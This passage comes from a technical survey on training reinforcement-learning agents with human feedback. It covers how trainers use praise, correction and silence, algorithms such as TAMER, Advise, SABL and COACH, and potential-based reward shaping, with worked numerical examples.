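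People's ratings only roughly matched the advantage. An alright dog that takes its usual detour is doing no better or worse than before, so the advantage of its first step is 0. Yet people rated that step −18.3, and their ratings of alright and good dogs did not detectably differ. They seem to have judged the dog partly against its own past and partly against the route they wanted. The experiment also made the comparison with past behavior easy to notice, because it told trainers how good the dog was and showed them examples beforehand.

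Human learners also appear to take a teacher's expectations into account. Ho and colleagues describe experiments by the psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others on what happens when learners believe a teacher already knows their ability. Learners can then find praise unwelcome and criticism encouraging, presumably because praise for an easy success suggests that the teacher expected little.

### Rewards for what the learner should do next

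In the kitchen experiment, where 18 people taught a simulated robot to bake a cake, Thomaz and colleagues found that people used rewards to tell the robot what to do next, as well as to respond to what it had already done. Trainers could attach a reward to a particular object by clicking on it. The instructions described these rewards as feedback, so trainers should have attached them to whatever the robot had just used, but eight people did so with fewer than half of theirs.

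The clearest case was when a trainer clicked on an empty bowl or baking tray to give a reward while the robot faced the shelf holding it. The robot had done nothing with the object to earn praise, so the trainer must have been suggesting that it pick the object up. Fifteen of the 18 participants gave rewards like this. The algorithm ignored which object the trainer had clicked and treated every reward as a result of what had just happened. If the robot had just turned away from the oven, a reward meant as "use the bowl" would have made it more likely to turn away from the oven again.

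Many trainers stopped clicking on objects after noticing that the clicks seemed to have no effect. But they gave more feedback overall as training went on, and by the third quarter some were near or above one reward per action. In the dog experiments, feedback faded instead, but the two results are not directly comparable because Ho and colleagues required a response to every move and measured its size, while the kitchen trainers could choose whether to respond. The kitchen robot also tended to improve in sudden jumps, and several people said they rewarded it more once they saw that their feedback was working.

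In a companion paper also called *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal changed the robot so that people could guide it as well as reward it. A second group of users trained this version, and its learning improved significantly on several measures. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) cites a related earlier finding that people used the reward signal less for encouragement when they had a separate button for motivating the learner.

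### What silence means

Trainers often give no feedback, and their reasons differ. Robert Loftin and colleagues distinguish reward-focused trainers, who praise correct moves and mostly ignore mistakes, from punishment-focused trainers, who correct mistakes and mostly ignore correct moves. If a reward-focused trainer praises nine out of ten correct moves and never comments on a wrong one, her silence is ten times as likely after a wrong move as after a correct one, so it amounts to mild criticism. Silence from a punishment-focused trainer would instead mean approval. An algorithm that records silence as 0 loses this information.

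Cederborg and colleagues studied silence with 26 volunteers who judged recorded games of Pac-Man, pressing one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. They were silent 30% of the time on average. At first, the instructions did not mention silence. Then the researchers told half the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Everyone then judged the same games again, with left and right reversed so they would look new.

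The researchers measured how useful each set of judgements was by giving it to a learning agent and averaging the agent's score over 1,000 games. For comparison, they included an agent with no teacher and one with a simulated teacher that knew a winning strategy.

| Teacher | Score on one board | Score on another board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, silence not mentioned | 462 | 413 |
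| People, told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| People, told that silence means disapproval | 459 | 410 |

The people did better than the simulated teacher, contrary to the researchers' expectations. The simulated teacher marked an action as bad whenever it differed from its one winning strategy, even if the action was part of another winning strategy. People could approve of several good strategies. Like the trainers who rewarded any step on the path, they may often have meant only that a move was acceptable, not that it was the best available.

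Telling people that silence meant approval made their judgements less useful, but telling them that it meant disapproval made almost no difference. The wording may explain this. The first group was told to press "correct" only when they were sure that Pac-Man had taken the best action, so they probably withheld much of the approval that had helped the agent before. The second group was told to press it whenever Pac-Man was acting reasonably well, which may be what most people had already been doing.

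## How can an agent learn from praise as a judgement of its actions?

If people use praise and correction to judge an agent's actions, the agent can use each comment to decide what to do the next time it is in a similar situation, without trying to collect praise. TAMER agents predict how the trainer would rate each action. Advise and SABL agents estimate the probability that an action is right, and COACH agents use the feedback to directly adjust how likely they are to choose each action.

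### Predicting the trainer's feedback

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, gave their method a name that stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. The agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a), its prediction of the feedback that the trainer would give for action a in state s. In the simplest version, it repeats four steps:

1. The agent predicts the feedback for every available action and takes the action with the highest prediction.
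2. The trainer presses a key for praise or correction, or does nothing.
3. If she has pressed a key, the agent compares her feedback with its prediction.
4. The agent moves the prediction part of the way towards her feedback.

If she does nothing, the agent's predictions don't change. She might have stopped paying attention, or she might be satisfied and letting the agent carry on with the task.

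The agent ignores future feedback, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered where each action leads. The problem then becomes ordinary supervised learning, in which the agent learns to predict her key presses. Its predictions do not have to be accurate, as long as they rank the actions correctly.

A TAMER agent usually does not need to try actions at random. When it does something unwanted, the trainer's corrections lower its prediction for that action until another action has a higher one, and the agent tries that action instead. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, found that this was enough exploration for their tasks. It is not enough when the trainer does not know about the best action, such as using the side door in the corridor example.

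### Which action was the praise for?

People take time to react. In mountain car, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, so it had always started another action before the trainer could press a key. Knox and Stone therefore divide the credit for each key press among recent actions. An action's share is the probability that the trainer was reacting to it, which they calculate from an assumed distribution of reaction times.

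For mountain car, they assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. If a key press arrives just as an action ends, the shares are as follows.

| Action | Time before the key press | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 seconds | 0 |
| One earlier | 0.15 to 0.30 seconds | 25% |
| Two earlier | 0.30 to 0.45 seconds | 37.5% |
| Three earlier | 0.45 to 0.60 seconds | 37.5% |

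The agent combines the actions, weighted by these shares, then predicts the feedback for the combination and adjusts its model to reduce the error. The calculation assumes that each key press is a comment on a single action. Knox and Stone accept that this assumption will sometimes be wrong, but they expect little harm because neighbouring actions share the credit anyway.

### Tetris in three games

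The first test was Tetris, in which a player stacks falling pieces and clears rows by filling them. The agent chose where each piece should land less than once per second, so trainers could comment on individual moves. It described each move by how it changed 22 features of the board, such as column heights and the number of holes, so praise for a move that left no holes raised its predictions for similar moves elsewhere.

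Nine people trained agents, five with a background in artificial intelligence and four with none in computer science. By the third game, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone compare this with an earlier program that learned without a trainer and needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines.

The count of three games leaves out the trainers' own learning, because Knox and Stone report data from each person's third training run, after two practice runs. The trainers could also recognise a good move from the start, while programs without a trainer had to learn which moves were good. The comparison therefore does not show that TAMER is the better learning algorithm, but it is a fair measure of how little experience the agent needed, which matters if every mistake could damage a robot.

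TAMER's best performance was also much worse than some slower methods'. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think the agent could improve further. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects whole strategies, averaged 586,103 lines after 3,000 games, almost 9,000 times TAMER's best. Knox and Stone suspect that TAMER's fixed-size updates limited its performance. They also suggest that the 22 features might be enough to describe an excellent strategy but not to predict a person's feedback.

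In mountain car, the result depended more on the trainer. On average, agents taught by the 19 trainers did better than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm tuned for 20 attempts during the first five attempts, and about equally well after that. Agents taught by the five best trainers stayed ahead throughout, while those taught by the five worst did somewhat worse than the standard algorithm.

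### Counting praise as evidence

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, start from the possibility that the trainer makes mistakes. Their method, Advise, treats each comment as a label, "right" or "wrong", which is correct with probability C. If d is the number of praises minus the number of corrections for an action in a given state, the probability that the action is right is

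C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

This is Bayes' rule with a starting probability of one half. If the action is right, each praise has probability C and each correction has probability 1 − C. If it is wrong, these probabilities are reversed. A praise and a correction therefore cancel out, so only d, the number of praises minus the number of corrections, matters. With C = 0.8 and d = 2, the probability that the action is right is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Ten praises and eight corrections give the same answer as two praises. If C is only 0.55, two praises raise the probability to about 0.60, and if C is 0.5, feedback carries no information.

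The formula allows several actions to be right in the same state. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assumed that the trainer has only one right action in mind, so praise for one action counts against the others. Suppose there are two actions and C is 0.8. An action praised twice has a 0.94 probability of being right if the trainer has said nothing about the other, but 0.80 if she has praised the other once. The assumption suits a trainer who wants one particular action, but not the volunteers in the Pac-Man study, who seem to have approved of several good strategies.

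An Advise agent also learns from the game's own rewards. It estimates from experience how likely each action is to be best, multiplies this by the probability from the feedback, and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. In a state with two actions, if one has a 30% chance of being best based on experience and a 94% chance based on feedback, its combined probability is about 87%. The designer does not have to decide how many points a "right" is worth.

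Griffith and colleagues tested this with a simulated teacher on small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger. They scored each method relative to the same agent without feedback, which counted as 0. With correct feedback after every move, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while adding the feedback to the game's rewards scored 0.54 and 0.11. Results were mixed when the teacher commented half the time and was right 80% of the time. Advise beat the best alternative in Frogger, by 0.22 to 0.09, but lost to the best alternative in Pac-Man, by 0.13 to 0.25.

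The designer has to estimate C. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made the agent learn little faster than without feedback. An estimate of 1 helped in these games but is risky. With that estimate, one mistaken correction reduces the probability of a good action from one half to zero, and the agent may wait a long time for another comment if feedback is rare.

A harder problem is that the simulated teacher made its mistakes at random, while people's mistakes are often systematic. Many of the dog trainers rewarded every step onto the path, including steps away from the house. Repeated comments cancel out random mistakes, but they make an Advise agent more confident in a systematic one. With C = 0.8, five praises for walking the wrong way bring the agent's estimate of the probability that this way is right to 99.9%.

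### Counting silence as well

Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL) adds the probability that the trainer says nothing. Suppose a trainer judges 80% of moves correctly, and comments on 90% of the moves she thinks are right but only 10% of those she thinks are wrong. The probability of silence is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 after a right move and 0.74 after a wrong one. If the agent starts with a 50% probability that its move was right, one silence lowers that to 26%, and two lower it to 11%. With a trainer who has the opposite habits, one silence would raise it to 74%.

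A second version, I-SABL, infers the trainer's habits from her feedback when the agent doesn't know them in advance. Loftin et al. (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, found that both versions learned from people faster than algorithms that treat feedback as a number. The task was a contextual bandit, in which a choice does not affect the next situation. Results were similar with simulated trainers in tasks with several steps. Peng, Loftin and colleagues (2015) also describe learning a trainer's habits as a way for the agent to learn faster.

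Learning from silence works only if the trainer is watching. If she steps away, a SABL agent still treats her silence as evidence. TAMER avoids this by ignoring silence, but it learns less from an attentive trainer.

### Putting feedback in place of the advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues adapted COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) from actor-critic algorithms, in which one component, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how much better or worse than expected each action turned out. In COACH, the trainer takes the critic's place, and the algorithm does not model the trainer's feedback.

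The policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers, θ. After action a in state s receives feedback f, the agent changes them by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes the action, ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that raises this probability fastest, and α sets the size of the step. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the agent trying some actions more often than others. Praise makes the action more likely and correction makes it less likely. For example, suppose a robot has two actions and a single θ, its preference for going forward, and α is 1. If the probability of going forward starts at 50%, one praise of +1 for going forward raises it to 62%, and a second raises it to 71%.

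An ordinary policy-gradient algorithm multiplies the same direction by the action's value or advantage, which on average improves the agent's expected return. If the trainer's feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH makes the same improvement without calculating any values. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that it converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. The trainer cannot see the agent's probabilities, so she has to estimate its current policy by watching it act.

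The trainer's praise should then fade, because a good action's advantage shrinks to 0 as the robot adopts it, while her corrections should become stronger. Suppose going forward is worth 10 and going back is worth 6. Going back has an advantage of −2 for a robot that chooses between them by coin toss, but −3.6 for one that goes forward nine times out of ten. A trainer who follows this pattern gives less feedback as the robot improves, without having to announce that training is over, but still objects strongly to a rare lapse.

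For fast robots, COACH also needs to assign delayed feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues match each comment to the action from d steps earlier, to allow for a reaction time of about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. They also keep an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions:

e ← λe + ∇π / π

θ ← θ + αfe

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the record fades. Feedback applies to only one action when λ is 0, but a single comment can affect a long sequence of actions when λ is close to 1.

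### Training a robot in two minutes

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five actions every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers trained it with a games controller that could send +1, −1 or +4. For +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, so an action's share of the credit halved in about half a second. For +4, λ was 0.9999, so halving took almost four minutes.

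The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. Three involved reacting to a pink ball, for example by following it. For the fourth, the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and turn away once it was close, then did the same with a cylinder. When both were present, the robot went back and forth between them. For the fifth, the trainer used the ball as a lure, a technique from animal training, to lead the robot to the cylinder. The trainer then gave a single reward of +4 for the whole trip, and afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

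With TAMER, the robot learned the three ball behaviours but not the other two. The failure with the lure is not surprising, because this version of TAMER credited only actions taken 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before the feedback. When the trainer taught the robot about the cylinder, it also forgot some of what it had learned about the ball.

To explain the forgetting, MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a simpler case. They taught the TAMER robot to stay still near the ball with many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still. After a single reward for this, it moved forward. If the predicted feedback was 5 for staying still and 3 for moving forward, for example, a reward of 1 would pull the prediction for staying still towards 1, possibly below 3. With COACH, by contrast, any praise strengthens the action.

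The robot study is more a demonstration than a fair comparison, because its only trainer knew the algorithms and used techniques that suit COACH, and the results are qualitative. The unlearning is stronger evidence because it follows from TAMER's update rule. But whether it counts as a mistake depends on what the trainer means by her feedback. If she is rating actions out of five and now gives a one, TAMER's interpretation of her feedback is correct and COACH's is wrong.

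### When the trainer does something else

Each method relies on the trainer to use feedback in a certain way.

| Method | What it needs from the trainer | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Ratings that include long-term effects and keep to a steady scale | The agent is short-sighted, or weaker praise undoes what stronger praise taught |
| Advise | Labels with random mistakes at a known rate | The agent wastes good feedback or becomes sure of a mistake |
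| SABL | Consistent habits and constant attention | The agent learns from an absent trainer's silence |
| COACH | Comparisons with the agent's current behaviour | Indiscriminate praise strengthens whatever the agent happens to do |

The last problem could be common, because trainers tend to be generous with praise. If a trainer praises going forward and going back equally, the two effects cancel out on average. But the robot makes one move at a time, and each praise makes that move more likely, so it can come to favour one direction by chance.

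An agent must also cope with a trainer who praises a mediocre action while it is an improvement and corrects it later. Suppose she praises a detour five times and then corrects it three times. With C = 0.8, Advise puts the probability that the detour is right at 99.9% before the corrections and 94% after them. A TAMER agent that moves its prediction halfway towards each new comment goes from 0.97 to about 0 after one correction, so it handles this change well, even though fading praise can mislead it. With the COACH update and a step size of 1, a robot that started at 50% chooses the detour 83% of the time after the praise and 74% after the corrections. The robot would change faster if her corrections were larger than her praise, as they would be if her feedback matched the advantage.

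Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, looked for one algorithm that could learn from several kinds of trainer. They considered reward feedback (the immediate worth of a step), policy feedback (1 if the action matches the trainer's target and 0 if not) and advantage feedback. Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies the weight of feedback by the discount factor γ at each step of an episode, and its eligibility trace does not fade. They prove that it converges for all three kinds of feedback, though possibly only to a local optimum or a saddle point, where improvement stalls.

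The original COACH has no discount factor γ, so it can make the wrong choice when the feedback is a reward. In one example, an agent can go right for an immediate reward of 10, or left for 4 now and 10 on the next step. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. COACH behaves as if γ were 1, so it goes left even when γ is below 0.6.

E-COACH is flexible because it credits each action with all the feedback that follows it in the episode. Under reward feedback, this lets the agent learn long-term consequences that a TAMER agent would miss. Under advantage feedback, the later comments average out to zero, so they do no harm. But under policy feedback, E-COACH again adds up praise. The proof compares an endless series of 1s with a series that has gaps, so it does not cover a task in which reaching the goal ends the praise. In the A-B-C corridor, with 1 for a correct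 step, 0 for a wrong one and γ = 0.9, entering the goal from C is worth 1, while stepping back and forth forever is worth 4.7.

Shah and colleagues also ran each algorithm ten times on a simulated 10-by-10 grid. E-COACH and Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did well with policy feedback, had difficulty with advantage feedback, and did badly with reward feedback. The simulated feedback was perfectly consistent, and Shah and colleagues note that people do not typically give one-step rewards.

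### Learning from images

The early systems relied on features that a designer chose, such as the holes in a Tetris board. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced these with a neural network that learns from the screen of the Atari game Bowling. Two successive screens contain 51,200 numbers, far too many to learn about from a trainer's few key presses. Before the trainer gave any feedback, the researchers taught part of the network to compress the screens to 100 numbers and reconstruct the screens from those numbers. The agent also stored all the trainer's feedback and learned from it repeatedly.

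Nine people each practised the bowling game for ten minutes, then trained an agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents overtook their trainers after seven minutes and a professional game tester after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up better than their trainers. This is possible because seeing how many pins have fallen is easier than aiming the ball. Two well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes, but they had to rely on the game's infrequent scores. The researchers tested only this game.

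The assumed delay between an action and its feedback also affected learning. Trainers tended to wait for the pins to fall, so their feedback came two to four seconds after the throw they were judging. The reaction-time distribution from the original TAMER work gives delays that long a probability of about 1% at most, so the throw received almost no credit. Agents learned better when Warnell and colleagues treated all delays from about 0.2 to 4 seconds as equally likely. The right assumption depends on both when the trainer can see the result and how fast she can press a key.

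*Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, extended the Advise approach in a similar way. Its neural network uses feedback that may be wrong to estimate whether an action is right, and generalises to situations the trainer has not commented on. In simulation, the method matched or beat the alternatives on average.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested Deep COACH in the game world Minecraft. Two of the authors trained agents to walk to a gold block or to patrol the edge of a room clockwise. The agents learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 comments. The patrol task shows an advantage of treating feedback as a judgement of actions, since an agent rewarded for being at a corner would simply stay there. Most of the comments were corrections, whereas the Tetris trainers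 gave mostly praise, and the comments became rarer as the agents improved. Arumugam and colleagues leave tests with ordinary users to future work.

The original COACH sometimes got stuck repeating one action, whatever the trainer did. This can happen because of its update rule: when an agent with two actions takes one of them 99% of the time, a correction changes its preference by only a fiftieth as much as it would at 50%. Deep COACH adds a term that keeps the action probabilities closer to equal, and its agent always takes the most likely action, so a few comments can change what it does.

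Both deep methods sometimes forgot what they had learned. Deep COACH usually recovered after a few more updates, while Deep TAMER sometimes did not. Arumugam and colleagues attribute Deep COACH's forgetting to updates from stored experience. The algorithm adjusts for changes in how likely the agent is to take an old action, but not for changes in the trainer's opinion of that action. Stored praise for a clumsy agent's first improvement can therefore keep strengthening an action that the trainer would now correct.

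## Can hints be added to a stated objective without changing it?

Hints may be worth adding even when a designer can state the objective exactly. An agent rewarded only for success may explore for a long time before it first succeeds. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) note in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that human guidance can greatly reduce training time even where a reward already exists. The obvious way to supply this guidance is a shaping reward, an extra reward for moves that look helpful.

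In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, so it had to learn to balance and steer at the same time. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward for the part of each lap that took it closer to the goal and was not punished for the rest.

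Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to a short row of positions. The bicycle gets −1 for each move and 100 for the move into the goal. If the designer adds 3 for every move to the right, a move right earns 2 and a move left still earns −1. Going right and then left therefore gains 1, which makes another positive reward cycle, this one created by the designer. Without discounting, the bicycle can earn more than the 100 points for reaching the goal by repeating the cycle enough times.

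### Charging for retreat

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a general solution in 1999. The designer gives every state a potential, Φ(s), which is a number for how promising that state is. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the bicycle example, the potential might rise by 3 with each position to the right. Moving right still earns 2, but moving left now loses 4. Moving right and then left loses 2 in total, as it did before the designer added hints.

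Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a shaping reward of this form leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment, and that any other form changes the best policy in some environment. A designer who knows the environment may still be able to use another form safely, but one who knows nothing about it can rely only on this form.

The proof works because the potentials cancel. Over a path from state s₀ to state s_T, the shaping rewards add up to

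[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains, the agent's policy has no influence on the starting state, so the second term is the same whatever the agent does. The first term shrinks to nothing in an endless task with discounting. If the episode ends, the designer can remove that term by giving the end state a potential of 0. The value of an action a in state s therefore becomes

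Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q is its value without the hints. All the actions in a state lose the same amount, so their order stays the same. Klassen notes that the equation holds for any policy, which means that nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal too. An action's advantage does not change at all, because the average it is compared with falls by Φ(s) as well.

The corridor with cells A, B and C illustrates the theorem. Suppose the true reward is 1 for entering the goal and 0 otherwise, the discount factor is 0.9, and the potentials are 0 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C and 0 for the goal. A robot on C can enter the goal immediately, or go back to B, return to C and then enter the goal.

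| Choice at C | Value without hints | Effect of the hints | Value with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the goal | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Turn back once, then enter | 0.81 | −2 | −1.19 |

For the second row, the shaped rewards are 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1 for turning back, 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 for returning to C, and 1 − 2 = −1 for entering the goal. Their discounted sum is −1.1 + 0.72 − 0.81 = −1.19. Entering at once is better by 0.19, with or without shaping. A robot that went back and forth forever would get −2, so looping is no longer worthwhile.

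### The potential of an end state

The robot can gain extra reward by moving to a state with high potential, but it loses that reward on its next move. If the episode ends first, the robot keeps it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) gives this as the reason for setting the potential of every end state to 0.

Suppose C also has a door to a cupboard, and entering the cupboard ends the episode with no reward. The designer gives the cupboard a potential of 2 because it is as close to the goal as C is. With the hint included, entering the cupboard gives 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2, compared with −1 for entering the goal, so the robot ends up in the cupboard. If the cupboard's potential were 0, entering it would give −2, and the robot would choose the goal.

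This mistake is easy to make because researchers often stop a training episode after a fixed number of steps, whatever state the agent is in. Müller and Kudenko point out that the last state before such a cut-off also needs a potential of 0. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits this solution to Grześ but deliberately omits it because a bonus that remains at the end of an episode can have a stronger effect on learning speed. The paper's full method has another way to recover the best policy.

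### How a hint can help without changing the answer

If the best policy stays the same, a shaping reward can only change how quickly the agent finds it. Ng, Harada and Russell suggested using an estimate of each state's value as its potential. In one of their tests, an agent crossed a grid in which moves went in the intended direction 80% of the time and each move earned a reward of −1. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate the number of moves needed. A square eight steps from the goal would take an estimated 10 moves, so its potential was −10.

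With perfect estimates, the agent would hardly need to plan. In the corridor, the true values of A, B and C are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If the designer uses them as potentials, every correct move gives a shaped reward of 0, while turning back at C gives −0.19. The shaped reward immediately reflects a consequence that was originally two steps away.

Even perfect potentials can fail to help. Müller and Kudenko tested them on a 25-by-25 grid and varied the agent's initial estimate of how good each action was. The agent learned quickly with initial estimates of 0.01, but with −1 or 1 it did not settle on a good route within 100,000 training steps. When the estimates start too high, each action turns out worse than estimated, so the agent tries all the others. When they start too low, the first action it tries looks better than the rest, even if it is bad.

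The starting estimates matter because they have the same effect as the potential. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this kind of shaping reward makes the same updates as a learner that lacks it but whose initial estimates are higher by the potential. A potential is therefore an initial guess about the task, which the agent's experience can later correct.

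### Why live praise rarely fits the formula

For her praise to fit the formula, a trainer would have to give oddly precise rewards. Suppose she uses the distance to the goal as a negative potential, as *Reward Engineering* suggests, so that A, B and C have potentials of −3, −2 and −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, she would have to give +1.2, +1.1 and +1 for the three steps forward, and −0.8 for turning back from C and −0.7 from B. She would also have to give +0.3 when the robot bumps into the wall behind A, because discounting makes A's negative potential count slightly less one step later.

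People give feedback differently. Most trainers praise more than they correct, so their feedback doesn't cancel out when the learner returns to where it started. They may also praise a step by a clumsy dog and criticise the same step by a skilled one, whereas a fixed potential always gives the same move the same reward.

One response is to ask people for something that converts more easily into a potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method by Grześ and Kudenko in which the designer supplies a plan and the potential depends on how much of it the agent has completed. The *Reward Engineering* lecture describes the simpler, related approach of giving a small reward the first time the agent reaches a milestone, such as picking up a key. The agent cannot earn this reward twice, so it gains nothing by dropping the key and picking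 it up again. But it keeps the reward, so a badly chosen milestone can still lead it away from the best route.

In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Knox and Stone turned a trainer's feedback into a potential. They started with a TAMER model, which predicts the trainer's feedback for each action, and used the highest prediction in each state as that state's potential. Of the eight methods they tested for combining feedback with a stated reward, this one had the least effect. They suggest that the feedback mostly ranked the actions available in a state and contained little information about which states were good. The trainers may have learned to give that kind of feedback, though, because only that kind is useful to a TAMER agent.

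Potentials can also depend on actions. The hint then shifts different actions by different amounts, and the agent has to add the potential back when it chooses. Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues used such potentials in a method called dynamic potential-based advice, which learns them from any advice a person can express as a reward. They believed that if the potentials started at 0, the agent would have nothing to add back.

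*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that this was wrong. The potentials start at 0 but change as the agent learns, so bad advice can permanently change the agent's policy. The original experiments did not reveal the problem because they used only good advice, such as a bonus for moving right or down when the goal was in the bottom right corner. Harutyunyan co-wrote the correction. When the researchers repaired the method, good advice no longer made the agent learn faster.

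### Using praise to guide exploration

The theorem restricts what a designer can permanently add to the reward. It doesn't restrict temporary hints, or hints that influence which actions the agent tries without entering its record of how well each action worked. Knox, Fasel and Stone had already argued in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (2009) that human feedback should be kept separate from the stated reward, because a trainer's comment reflects her view of an action's long-term effects.

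In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) compared four ways of combining a TAMER model with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In the table, H is the predicted feedback, Q is the agent's estimate of an action's value under the stated objective, and β is the weight of the hint.

| Method | How the agent uses the predicted feedback |
|---|---|
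| Reward shaping | Adds βH to every reward |
| Q augmentation | Adds βH to Q both when choosing and when learning |
| Action biasing | Adds βH to Q only when choosing |
| Control sharing | Takes the TAMER agent's action with probability β, and otherwise chooses for itself |

Knox and Stone tested the methods on mountain car and on cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. A combination succeeded fully if it beat both the TAMER agent and the ordinary learner, over the whole run and at its end. Action biasing and control sharing did so on both tasks. Reward shaping improved on the ordinary learner in mountain car but made no significant difference in cart pole, even with the best weight they tried. Q augmentation did better than reward shaping but worse than the other two. Methods did better the more directly they affected the agent's choices and the less they interfered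 with its learning from experience.

These results come from two small tasks, and one of the researchers trained the model for cart pole, but there is good reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere. With action biasing, a mistaken hint can make the agent try a bad action, but the agent still records the true result, whereas reward shaping adds the mistake to the result it records.

The agent's starting estimates mattered here too. In their 2010 experiments on mountain car, Knox and Stone found that nearly all the combinations worked better when the agent began with low estimates. If the estimates were too high, following the trainer's advice lowered the estimates for the recommended actions first, so the actions she disliked looked better by comparison.

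Knox and Stone also faded the hint in three of the eight methods they tested in 2010, multiplying its weight by 0.98 after each episode. About 13% of the original weight remains after 100 episodes and almost none after 500. The theorem's restriction then no longer applies even to a hint added to the reward, because the agent eventually learns from the stated reward alone. Several combinations reached better final performance in 500 episodes than the ordinary learner did in 1,000.

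Behboudian and colleagues combined fading with action biasing in a method called policy invariant explicit shaping. The agent learns one set of values from the stated reward and another from the advice. It uses both to choose actions at first, then gradually stops using the advice values. In their experiments, the agent learned faster from good advice and still found the best policy after bad advice.

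How long this takes depends on the schedule. Suppose the trainer wrongly prefers turning back at C, so that its predicted feedback is 1.5 higher than that for entering the goal. The true value of entering the goal is only 0.19 higher, so the hint outweighs this difference until its weight falls below about 0.13. If the weight starts at 1 and falls by 2% per episode, that takes about 100 episodes. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticises fixed schedules because the agent may follow bad advice for too long and abandon good advice too early.

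A trainer may also want to step in after the agent has begun to learn. To allow this, Knox and Stone made the weight rise in situations like those the trainer had recently commented on and fall when she stopped commenting. Agents with this feature did better than the ordinary learner on both tasks, but with only three training runs per condition, the differences were not statistically significant.

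### When a different reward gives better results

Hints that leave the best policy unchanged are most useful to an agent that can find that policy. The myopic robot from the first section cannot, because it counts only its next reward. In the corridor with a true reward of 1 at the goal, it has no reason to prefer either direction on A or B. Suppose the designer adds the same hints as before, still calculated with a discount factor of 0.9. Stepping forward now earns 0.9 on A and 0.8 on B, more than going back earns on either. On C, entering the goal gives −1 and turning back gives −1.1. The robot therefore walks straight to the goal, although it is maximising its next reward, including the hint, and not the true objective.

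Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg made this point more generally in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They separated the designer's measure of success, which they called fitness, from the reward the agent learns from. They searched many possible rewards for the one whose agents achieved the highest fitness. The designer could use fitness as the reward for an agent with unlimited time and ability, but a limited agent may achieve higher fitness with a different reward.

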